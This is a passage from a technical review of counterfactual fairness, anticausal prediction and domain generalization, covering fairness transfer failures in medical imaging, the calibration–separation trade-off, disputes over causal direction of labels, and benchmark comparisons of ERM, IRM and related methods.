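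Anthis and Veitch also proved that, under either kind of selection, the best counterfactually fair predictor on the biased sample is the most accurate of all predictors in the population without selection. For selection on the label, the sample and the population must have the same label rates. Their test used census income data with a simulated attribute. With selection on the label, the fair predictor was 86.6% accurate on unselected data, compared with 85.7% for a model that used V and 86.5% for one that left V out. In each of the three settings, the fair predictor's gap was at most 0.004 on the matching criterion and between 0.08 and 0.82 on the other two.

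They describe each criterion in the table as equivalent to counterfactual fairness under an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that exactly cancel. The earlier finding that separation does not guarantee invariance did not rely on this assumption. The predictor that follows sign A in women and sign B in men satisfies separation only because the two signs happen to be equally reliable, so faithfulness excludes it.

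That assumption is least safe for a model trained with a fairness penalty, because the training rewards cancellation. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) makes this point about independence. It disputes the argument in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) that any algorithm that satisfies independence needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair.

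Silva's counterexample is a score that measures how many standard deviations a person is above or below the average of their own group. If the feature is normally distributed in each group, the score satisfies independence exactly. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a woman's feature value and the value she would have had as a man. If the two are perfectly correlated, a woman one standard deviation above the women's average would also have been one above the men's, and her score would not change. If they are uncorrelated, her score as a man could have been anything. No experiment can measure this correlation, because nobody observes both values for the same person.

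The implication can also fail in the other direction. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of faces in two photo collections, and had people discard bad edits. They kept 230 edited images for CelebA, where the task was to detect blond hair, and 144 for LFW, where it was to detect smiles. They compared ordinary training with two methods that use edited images. One adds them to the training data, and the other also penalizes different predictions for the two versions of a face.

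| Training method | CelebA: predictions changed by the edit | CelebA: separation gap | LFW: predictions changed by the edit | LFW: separation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Edited images added | 4.7% | 44.7 | 12.2% | 7.9 |
| Penalty on differences | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |

The penalty cut the changed predictions by about three quarters on CelebA and about half on LFW, but the separation gap grew on both. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is correlated with visible sex characteristics but not caused by them. The edits do not change hair length, so a model can rely on it and still pass the counterfactual test. In terms of the pneumonia graph, hair length belongs to X* because V does not affect it, yet it is associated with V even among people with the same label. Veitch and colleagues' theory assumes that no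 such association exists, which they had named as its main limitation.

### Whether such counterfactuals mean anything

A more basic objection is that questions like "what if this person had been of another race?" have no definite answer. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, an imaginary Black defendant whom a court's software rates as high-risk because of where he has lived, his jobs and his arrests. A White Bob might have been born to White parents, or to the same parents with different ancestors, and might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or another. Each version has a different record and could get a different rating.

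Anthis and Veitch offer their results to people willing to commit to at least part of a causal structure, and do not try to settle the matter. Silva calls one form of the objection an "old favorite zombie". People who make it reason that because race has many components, and no single intervention obviously controls them all, no aspect of race can be a cause. Silva rejects that conclusion, but accepting that some aspects of race are causes does not determine which version of Bob to use.

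Makar and D'Amour avoid the problem by using risk invariance, which compares populations instead of two versions of one person. Their propositions require the features given label and sex to have the same distribution everywhere, and X* to be independent of sex given the label. Neither condition refers to the X-ray a particular woman would have had as a man. However, risk invariance gives a weaker guarantee for individuals. The predictor that switches between signs A and B has constant risk and equal error rates, but it still treats the same signs differently in women and men.

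### The conflict with calibration

Separation also conflicts with calibration within groups. In the running example, the classifier based on X* gives an 80% probability of disease when the sign is present and 20% when it is absent. Both figures are correct for the training population as a whole but wrong within each group.

| Stable sign | Reported probability | Actual share sick, V = 1 | Actual share sick, V = 0 |
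|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| Absent | 20% | 69% | 3% |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk more often than White ones. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

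The theorem needs only part of separation: the average score of people with the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people without it. Call these averages a and b. If the scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its true rate of the outcome, p:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p × (1 − a + b) = b

Unless 1 − a + b is zero, only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have the same rate. If that expression is zero, then a must be 1 and b must be 0, so the predictions are perfect. Calibration within groups and separation are therefore compatible only when the groups have equal rates or the model makes no errors. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these two cases holds approximately.

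On the ideal distribution, the disease is equally common in both groups, and the classifier based on X* meets both criteria. In each group, 80% of the people given an 80% probability of disease have it. The criteria conflict only when Y and V are correlated.

In the training data, the classifier that uses both X* and V is perfectly calibrated within each group, but it gives sick patients an average score of 92% in one group and 25% in the other. Hardt and colleagues see this calibration as a sign that a score uses the protected attribute for predictive power, not as protection against discrimination. The calibration also fails when the shortcut reverses, as in the original example, and scores of 97% are then right only 31% of the time. The classifier that uses X* alone remains correct for the population as a whole.

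Which error matters more depends on whether the difference between the groups is real and lasting. If it came from the way a hospital collected its records, the 97% does not apply to patients elsewhere. If the disease is that much more common in one group wherever the model is used, a patient from that group without the sign has a 69% chance of being sick, but a model that satisfies separation predicts 20%.

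## Fairness failures in medical imaging when the assumptions break, 2020 to 2026

Separation is guaranteed to keep a model's risk constant across hospitals that differ only in the link between the label and the attribute. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners, their patients and how they record diagnoses. Several studies have found that a model that treats groups equally at one hospital can treat them unequally at another.

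### How medical images differ between hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies these differences by where they arise. In an anticausal task, the disease affects the patient's anatomy, which a scanner then turns into an image.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | How common the disease is | A clinic with more sick patients | Reweight the cases by label |
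| Manifestation shift | The anatomy of patients with a given diagnosis | Patients who arrive at a later stage | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition shift | How the anatomy appears in the image | A new scanner | Standardize the images or adapt the model |

Prevalence shift is another name for label shift. In this scheme, a change in the link between sex and pneumonia counts as manifestation shift, but this case is manageable because the pneumonia graph provides the strong assumptions needed.

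Selection can distort a dataset too. In an example from Castro and colleagues, dermatologists biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy-confirmed diagnoses leaves out the lesions that looked harmless.

### What a network can read from a chest X-ray

An attribute can become a shortcut only if the image reveals it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to predict patient attributes from X-rays. They used X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital and from two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

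| Attribute | Single hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older or younger than about 60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Race (Black or not) | 0.66 | – | – |
| Insurance (Medicaid or not) | – | 0.70 | – |

The insurance result probably reflects age, since age alone predicted insurance equally well.

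Jabbour and colleagues then trained networks to diagnose heart failure at the single hospital and pneumonia in the public collections. In the skewed training data, the attribute matched the diagnosis in every case, while in the test data the two were unrelated. Makar and D'Amour later modelled their own pneumonia experiment on this work. When the attribute was sex, AUROC fell everywhere:

| Data | Trained without the skew | Trained with the skew |
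|---|---|---|
| Single hospital | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Most real correlations are not perfect, but some real shortcuts are strong. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for collapsed lungs did worse on two public collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. Because the drain is inserted after diagnosis, it cannot help identify undiagnosed patients. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines such shortcuts in a newer model that learns from medical images and text.

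### Fairness at a second site

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, study two models whose fairness did not carry over from one site to another. They begin with the result that any gap in error rates between groups stays the same if the features have the same distribution at both sites among people with the same label and attribute (X ⊥ E given Y and V). Makar and D'Amour rely on the same condition in their proof when they treat the risk in each combination of label and attribute as constant.

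The first model identified skin conditions from photographs. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two American states and applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on the American data and 12.86 on the Colombian data.

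To find out what had changed, they tested each variable in their causal graph separately. The test reweights the cases so that the variable's direct causes have the same distribution at both sites, then checks whether the variable's average still differs. For the photographs, it compares the outputs of a classifier instead of raw pixels. Three things had changed:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
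- Among people of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency.
- The photographs differed even among people with the same diagnosis, age and sex.

The last difference violates the condition for fairness to carry over. Part of this difference was unrelated to skin. Among women over 65 with the same common diagnosis, the median case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia.

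The second model used hospital records instead of images. It used data from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether they would stay there for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units at the same medical centre. They also adjusted its predictions to satisfy separation across age groups almost exactly in the general units, which reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 11.4 and the separation gap from 0.05 to 0.16.

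The cardiac patients had different illnesses and treatments, and the model's inputs did not include the reason for admission. The length of a stay also does not cause the earlier measurements, so the task is not anticausal and the result does not contradict Makar and D'Amour's theorem. But it shows that enforcing separation at one site can make things worse at another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran a much larger test on chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or the absence of any finding. They then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in how often a network missed disease. Separation requires both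 this rate and the rate of false alarms to be equal across groups.

In Boston, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Networks whose internal features encoded more information about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. Several training methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of AUROC. But for the "no finding" task, the fairer networks also had larger calibration gaps between groups, in line with the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

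Networks that had been accurate in Boston generally remained accurate at the new sites, but their fairness was much less predictable. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98.

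A model's fairness gap changes when its performance drops more for one group than another. A network trained on CheXpert, from California, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at nearly the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Performance losses at outside sites are common. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that specificity fell by up to 24% at such sites, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests.

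Yang and colleagues also confirmed that disease rates and images differed between sites, overall and within most groups. But they did not compare the images of patients who shared both a diagnosis and an attribute, the comparison relevant to Makar and D'Amour's guarantee. Their results therefore show that fairness often fails to carry over in practice, without showing which assumption failed.

The size of the problem varies by specialty. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), reports gaps below 2 points for skin images. For retinal disease, the rate of missed cases differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by 3 points between women and men.

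Yang and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to keep monitoring fairness after they start using a model. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration relies on developers' own assessments and does not require tests on outside data. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data early from the site where the model will be used, so that developers can test for shifts before choosing a remedy.

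### When a disease looks different in different groups

The guarantee can fail in at least three ways, each affecting a different part of the argument. First, the disease itself may look different in different groups, as in Makar and D'Amour's example of heart traces from children and adults. The attribute V then affects the signs of disease themselves, so no X* can contain all the evidence and be unaffected by V.

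Suppose a sign on the trace matches the diagnosis in 90% of adults and 60% of children, and half of all patients are sick. Separation requires equal error rates in both groups. Since nobody can read the children's traces more accurately, the model has to become less accurate for adults.

| Share of adults among patients | Accuracy when following the sign | Best accuracy under separation |
|---|---|---|
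| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% |

The first step of the argument still holds, because a model that satisfies separation has the same risk whatever the mix of patients. But the argument also claims that the best such model is the most accurate one when label and attribute are unrelated, and that claim fails. In this example, a model that satisfies separation has constant accuracy and is never more accurate than one that simply follows the sign.

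A model may also need the attribute to interpret the image. Suppose a waveform indicates disease in adults but is normal in children, so that it matches the diagnosis in 90% of adults and 10% of children. A model that takes age into account can be 90% accurate in both groups, and it satisfies separation even though it uses the attribute. A model that ignores age is right only half the time if there are equally many adults and children.

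Whether a model should use such a difference depends on where it comes from. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of "A causal perspective on dataset bias in machine learning for medical imaging", contrasts two cases. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a model should take this into account. But if clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics in another, the disease will look more advanced in the first region only because of the referral policy. The two cases can produce the same statistics, so the data alone cannot show which one applies. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy for the second case except collecting better data.

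### When the records are less accurate for one group

Separation compares people with the same true label, but a dataset contains only recorded labels. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group is sick. Doctors diagnose every sick man but miss 40% of the sick women. The records then list 700 women as healthy, but 200 of them are sick.

A classifier that detected the disease perfectly would flag those 200 women, or 29% of the women recorded as healthy, but none of the men recorded as healthy. Judged by the records, it would violate separation and seem biased against women. A classifier that reproduced the records would satisfy separation but miss 40% of the sick women.

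The argument fails here because X* and V are not independent given the label. Both the disease and the patient's sex affect the recorded label, which makes it a collider, and conditioning on it links sex to the signs of disease. The perfect classifier satisfies the independence criterion in this example because it flags half of each group. This agrees with Anthis and Veitch's earlier finding that independence is the matching criterion when the attribute affects only the recorded label.

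The claim that risks stay constant fails too. At a hospital where only a tenth of the women are sick and doctors still miss 40% of the sick women, about 4% of the women recorded as healthy are sick, compared with 29% at the other hospital. The typical X-ray of a woman recorded as healthy therefore differs between the two hospitals, even though the disease looks the same and doctors miss the same share of cases.

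This problem could affect the public collections, because software extracted the labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from the text of radiology reports. Jones and colleagues imagine a similar program that labels English reports more accurately than Spanish ones. Patients in Spanish-speaking places would then have less accurate labels, and an image classifier could link those labels to traces left by the local scanners. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the errors, because the test labels would contain them too. Jones and colleagues suggest relabelling the data under a consistent policy, because correcting the errors statistically requires assumptions that may be hard to justify.

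Unequal labelling can also be legitimate. Doctors consider a patient's age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases, so two patients of different ages with the same scan may rightly receive different diagnoses. A model can learn this practice, as long as the hospitals using the model follow the same diagnostic criteria.

### When a group is hardly present

Makar and D'Amour also assume overlap, meaning that every combination of label and attribute appears in the training data. If a combination is rare, the theorem still holds, but it is hard to establish that a model satisfies separation.

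Even a large collection can contain few images of a given disease in a small group. MIMIC-CXR, one of the collections that Yang and colleagues used, has 357,167 images, of which 1.5% are of Asian women and 3.4% show a collapsed lung. If the condition is as common in Asian women as in everyone else, about 180 images show an Asian woman with a collapsed lung, and about 27 of those are in the 15% set aside for testing. If a network detected 80% of those 27 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 65% and 95%. The uncertainty is greater if several images come from the same patient.

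Yang and colleagues limited their racial comparison to White and Black patients because they chose groups with enough cases. Four of the six collections do not record race, so nobody can use them to check whether a model treats racial groups equally.

One way around missing combinations is to learn from a different disease. In one experiment, Jabbour and colleagues used training data in which every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. No reweighting or penalty could separate age from disease in such data. They first trained a network on the two public collections, then on pneumonia cases from their own hospital, where the diagnosis was not linked to age. They then froze its features and trained only the last layer on the skewed heart failure data.

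This raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 on test patients whose age was unrelated to their diagnosis. With only 111 test patients, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.54 to 0.77 before and 0.73 to 0.92 after. The method also requires a related disease whose data do not have the same skew.

### Whether removing group information helps

Many fairness methods train a network so that its internal representation contains no information about the attribute. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) call such a method effective if it removes information that ordinary training would have used, and harmless if the remaining representation predicts the label as well as the full input does. They prove that no method can be both if the training and test data have the same distribution.

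The proof has two parts:

1. With unlimited data, ordinary training uses information about V only if it helps to predict the label. An effective method must therefore have removed something useful in the training data.
2. A harmless method must have removed nothing useful in the test data.

Both can be true only if the two distributions differ.

The theorem concerns representations that are independent of V overall, rather than independent of V given the label. As before, requiring overall independence penalizes even the real signs of a disease that is more common in one group.

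Jones and colleagues tested whether removal helps after a change in distribution. Their 660 training runs used chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, and covered 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They left one group's training data intact and altered the other's by dropping cases, corrupting images or corrupting labels, then tested the networks on unaltered data.

| Problem in the training data | Accuracy after removing group information, compared with ordinary training |
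|---|---|
| None | The same or lower for both groups |
| One group has a different disease rate | Little benefit |
| The disease looks different in one group | Higher for the disadvantaged group if the images clearly reveal the attribute |
| One group has less accurate labels | Little benefit |

Removing information about the attribute did the most damage when the attribute was hard to infer from the image. Jones and colleagues suggest that in these cases the features that reveal the attribute are more closely entangled with those that reveal the disease, so removing the attribute features also damages the disease features.

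These results are nearly the opposite of what their 2023 paper suggested. In that paper, Jones and colleagues thought that removing group information might help when disease rates differ between groups, and doubted that anything would fix differences in appearance. One likely reason is that corrupting one group's images doesn't change disease rates, so the method is less likely to discard real signs of disease.

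The evidence from Yang and colleagues is more favourable to removing group information. They compared six training methods in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. They considered only networks nearly as accurate as the best ordinary one in Boston. The method that removed group information had the smallest average fairness gaps at the new sites. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the attribute also worked better than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston.

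Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy, while Yang and colleagues measured the fairness gap between groups, which can shrink because the better-served group gets worse. Yang and colleagues' statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. They report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a comparison of 42 results per method could not produce. These values probably come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate observations.

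The best method in their comparison removed group information overall. This is also surprising, because the comparison included a version that removes it within each label, as the anticausal theory recommends. If the attributes were only weakly linked to the diagnoses, the two versions would have nearly the same aim.

A decisive test would require biased training data and unbiased test data from real patients. Jones and colleagues point out that a developer who had the unbiased data could train on them instead.

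## Disputes over which tasks are anticausal, 2019 to 2026

Some of the failures in medical imaging arose because hospital records contain the doctor's conclusion, which may differ from what the patient had. The same difference underlies a disagreement about which tasks are anticausal. A task is anticausal if the label stands for the fact that produced the image, but if the label is the judgement of someone who looked at the image, then the image causes the label.

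### Labels that people assign to images

Schölkopf and colleagues call digit recognition anticausal because they take the label to be the digit that the writer intended. "Invariant Risk Minimization", by Arjovsky and colleagues, ends with a dialogue between two imaginary graduate students, one of whom presents the opposite view. This student, Eric, has attended a lecture by Schölkopf and disagrees with it. He says that in most supervised learning, people look at an image and assign a label, and the developer hopes that the model will imitate their mental process. Eric concludes that the task is causal because the image causes the label.

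Eric concludes that the expected label for a given image is the same in every environment if labelling is close to deterministic and people in every environment label in the same way. One aim of having several people label each image is to make the labelling more deterministic. Irma infers that ordinary training (ERM) then has a good chance of success, which would explain why it works so well in practice. Both accept that ERM can still fail if the new images are unlike the training images, or if the data or the model are too limited.

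Irma also points out that some labels do not come from the input. For example, an X-ray's label could come from a tumour biopsy on the same patient rather than from someone looking at the X-ray. Such a task may be anticausal, and Irma expects a search for invariance to help with it.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different variables. A figure that accompanies the dialogue places both in one chain:

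fact → image → assigned label

Schölkopf and colleagues use Y for the digit the writer intended, and Eric uses it for the label readers give the image. The two usually agree, but a writer may intend a 1 and produce something that everyone reads as a 7. The task is therefore anticausal, with a few wrong labels, if a developer wants to recover the writer's intention, but causal if the goal is to reproduce the readers' answers.

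### A radiologist's report as the label

Predicting chest X-ray labels taken from radiologists' reports can be treated as a causal or an anticausal task, and the choice affects which penalty is right. In the running example, V matches the disease in 90% of cases and the stable sign matches it in 80%. The table shows how a classifier that follows the sign performs when judged against three different labels.

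| What the label records | Share flagged among positive labels, V = 1 and V = 0 | Share of positive labels among those flagged, V = 1 and V = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The disease, from a later test | 80% and 80% | 97% and 31% |
| A radiologist's reading of the sign, always correct | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| A radiologist's reading of the sign, wrong 10% of the time | 96% and 76% | 90% and 90% |

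If the label records the disease, the task is anticausal. The classifier satisfies f ⊥ V given Y, and the conditional penalty fits.

A radiologist who always reads the sign correctly meets Eric's conditions. The sign fully determines the label and V adds no further information about it, so with enough data, ordinary training learns to follow the sign without needing a penalty.

If the radiologist makes occasional errors, the conditional penalty penalizes the right classifier, because the sign is rarer in the V = 0 group and a larger share of that group's positive labels are therefore mistakes. Among patients with the same sign, the share of positive labels is still equal across groups, or Y ⊥ V given f. With hospitals in place of groups, IRM approximates this condition.

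The marginal penalty is wrong for all three labels because the disease itself is more common in one group. It would be appropriate if the link between group and label arose during labelling. For example, radiologists at a hospital with mostly female patients might report pneumonia more readily, even though the disease is equally common in both sexes.

In practice, a radiologist often also knows the patient's symptoms and blood results, which reflect the disease by routes other than the image. The report is then partly an effect of the image and partly an effect of the disease, so none of these conditions holds exactly.

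Arjovsky and colleagues give another reason for caution about matching features within each label. In Colored MNIST, one label covers the digits 0 to 4. If a new environment has more 3s and fewer 1s, the mix of images with that label changes, although each image still has the same chance of getting the label. A method that forces the images with that label to match across environments would then correct a harmless difference.

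### What data can reveal about direction

With only two variables, a statistical test for causal direction has no conditional independences to check. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that an unrestricted causal model can fit the data in either direction, because its noise could switch between completely different functions from one case to the next. A test therefore has to restrict the noise.

The additive-noise model assumes that

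effect = φ(cause) + noise

where φ is some function and the noise is independent of the cause. To apply it, one predicts each variable from the other and checks whether the errors are independent of the input. Apart from some exceptions, at most one direction passes, and that direction is taken to be the causal one.

The earlier example X = Y + N, with Y uniform between 0 and 10 and N uniform between −1 and 1, shows why this can work. Predicting X from Y leaves an error that is uniform between −1 and 1 for every value of Y. In the other direction, Y can be anywhere from 4 to 6 when X = 5, but only from 0 to 0.5 when X = −0.5. The size of the error depends on X, so a backward model with independent error does not fit.

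The best-known exception is a linear relation with normally distributed variables. If X = Y + N, where Y and N are independent and each has variance 1, then Y also equals X/2 plus noise of variance ½ that is independent of X. Both directions pass the independence test, so more data would not show which one is causal.

Sometimes neither direction passes, because the noise is not additive or a hidden common cause affects both variables, and the method then can't find the direction. Tasks with shortcuts often have hidden common causes. The result is also for pairs of real-valued variables, whereas a diagnosis is usually yes or no and an X-ray has thousands of pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves take the direction as known in the learning methods they build on this model.

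Two balanced yes-or-no variables are a particularly clear example of ambiguity. Suppose X* and Y agree in 75% of cases, so that both equal 1 in 37.5% of cases, both equal 0 in 37.5%, and each mixed combination occurs in 12.5%. Drawing Y first and copying it to X* with a 25% error rate produces these figures, and so does drawing X* first and copying it to Y with the same error rate. The digit and the label in Colored MNIST are related this way.

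Data from several environments can distinguish the two causal directions. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different disease rates, P(X* | Y) was the same at both but P(Y | X*) was not, which suggests that the disease causes the sign. But this comparison requires knowing which part of the image is X*, which is usually what the developer is trying to learn. Gains from unlabelled data are another possible clue. They differ between groups of tasks but vary too much to classify a single task.

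When a dataset has many variables, algorithms can use conditional independences to look for causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested three such algorithms on tables of personal and medical data. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm in four of 14, and the FCI algorithm in one of 14. The causes of unemployment returned by the PC algorithm included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

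Many such tasks have features that are causes of the label and others that are effects. In Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task, education and past smoking affect the risk of the disease, while high blood pressure and heart disease are among its effects. Obesity, diet and exercise also affect the risk, but they can change as a result of the disease, since people with diabetes have a reason to change their habits and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classed four as clear causes, 13 more as possible causes and six as effects.

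No single independence penalty suits a task whose features include both causes and effects of the label. If a hidden common cause links V to the label, conditioning on the label closes the path from V to the effects but opens one from V to the causes.

### The benchmark comparisons of 2020

While theorists worked out which method suits which causal direction, large experiments raised the question of whether any of the methods helped. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the study three times. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. The rule for choosing among the settings mattered more, since ERM's average ranged from 63.8% to 68.9% depending on the rule.

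Two of their methods are directly relevant to causal direction. DANN trains the features so that a second network cannot predict which environment an image came from, which is the marginal condition φ(X) ⊥ E. C-DANN does the same among images with the same label, which is the anticausal condition φ(X) ⊥ E given Y. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the seven datasets.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | DANN | C-DANN |
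|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| A training environment left out in turn | 63.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| The test environment | 68.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

C-DANN never beat ERM on average, and it beat DANN only when the researchers chose the settings using the test environment. The comparison is a limited test of the theory, because the conditions that C-DANN and DANN enforce differ little when label rates are similar across environments. Both methods are also hard to train. On Colored MNIST, when the researchers chose the settings by leaving out one training environment at a time, C-DANN had an accuracy of 31.1%, with a standard error of 8.5 points.

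Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, objected that many benchmarks use artificial changes, such as coloured digits. They assembled ten datasets whose environments differ for natural reasons, and where these differences greatly reduce the performance of ordinary training. On tumour detection, accuracy fell from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one. They compared ERM with IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments. The table shows results for five of the ten datasets. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for iWildCam, which uses an F1 score.

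| Dataset and task | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours at a new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam: animals seen by new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| RxRx1: altered gene in a new batch of cells | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW: land use in later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

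CivilComments was the only dataset on which all three alternatives clearly helped. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM there to their implementation, which sampled the minority group more often. The figures for Camelyon17 vary by six to eight points between training runs, so they are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

### Whether the benchmarks tested the right methods

Wang and Veitch replied in 2022 that many benchmark tasks are anticausal, but that none of the methods tested enforce φ(X) ⊥ E given Y. Their point about the methods holds for WILDS, where CORAL compares environments without regard to the label. It holds less well for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, which included C-DANN.

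Wang and Veitch cite two studies in support. By their account, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2020) found that methods enforcing the conditional version consistently outperformed methods enforcing the marginal one on tasks that Wang and Veitch consider anticausal. This agrees with the theory, but outperforming the marginal version shows little if that version does worse than ERM.

In the other study, Wiles and colleagues (2021) found that learned data augmentation, which trains on automatically altered images, consistently improved performance. Wang and Veitch interpret this technique as a way of enforcing the conditional version. Under their theorem, however, ideal augmentation works for every causal structure, so its success is weak evidence that matching the method to the causal direction helped.

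Whether the benchmarks are anticausal also depends on the dispute about labels. RxRx1 is clearly anticausal, since experimenters altered a gene and then photographed the cells. CivilComments is causal by Jin and colleagues' rule of thumb, because the comment existed before anyone judged it toxic. The contested cases are photographs that people labelled afterwards. The benchmark scores alone can't show whether ERM does well on these because the tasks are causal, as Eric would say, or the other methods do badly because the tasks are anticausal, as Wang and Veitch would say.

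### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt tested the simpler claim that models generalize better if they use only causes of the label. For 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, income and voting, they used published research to decide which features were causes. They then trained about 42,000 models and tested them in new environments, such as other groups of people.

Models that used all the features were the most accurate in new environments in all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error. They also lost no more accuracy there than the causal models did, except in one task where the causal model avoided a loss by nearly always predicting the more common label. In seven of the tasks, the clear causes were such weak predictors that models using only those causes often did essentially the same thing.

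Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the label. Used alone, these effects predicted no better than a constant, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in new environments. But adding them to the causes improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks. This is evidence against the advice to use only causes, and it is encouraging for anticausal prediction, which has only effects to work with.

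In the eight tasks with enough environments for IRM and similar methods, none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the broader set of possible causes. The comparison did not include a penalty that matches environments within each label, so it did not test Wang and Veitch's main recommendation.

Nastl and Hardt stress that their results do not contradict the theory. Causal features guarantee the lowest worst-case error when the other features can change without limit, but the changes in these datasets were probably much milder. In their simulations, causal features performed best only after a strong shift.

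They also offer a partial explanation for why ordinary training works. If every environment is a reweighted version of the others, they say, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, because P(Y | X) then stays the same, but not if the weights also depend on the label. In the running example, reversing the shortcut changes only how common each pair of label and attribute is, yet the accuracy of the previously best classifier falls to 10%.

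### Pretrained models and a few new labels

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods based on invariance or augmentation still do not consistently beat ERM, but that ensembles do, by a large margin. These ensembles combine several models, or average one model's weights from different points in training, as SWAD does.

A good representation has to drop unstable information and keep everything in the input that bears on the stable part. Vuong and colleagues suggest that invariance penalties pursue the first goal at the expense of the second. With few training environments, nobody can verify that a representation is invariant everywhere, and a penalty that pushes toward invariance may discard useful evidence, as the marginal penalty did in the example with two hospitals. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles help because they preserve more of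 this evidence. However, their analysis assumes that the stable part causes the label, so it does not directly cover anticausal tasks with changing label rates.

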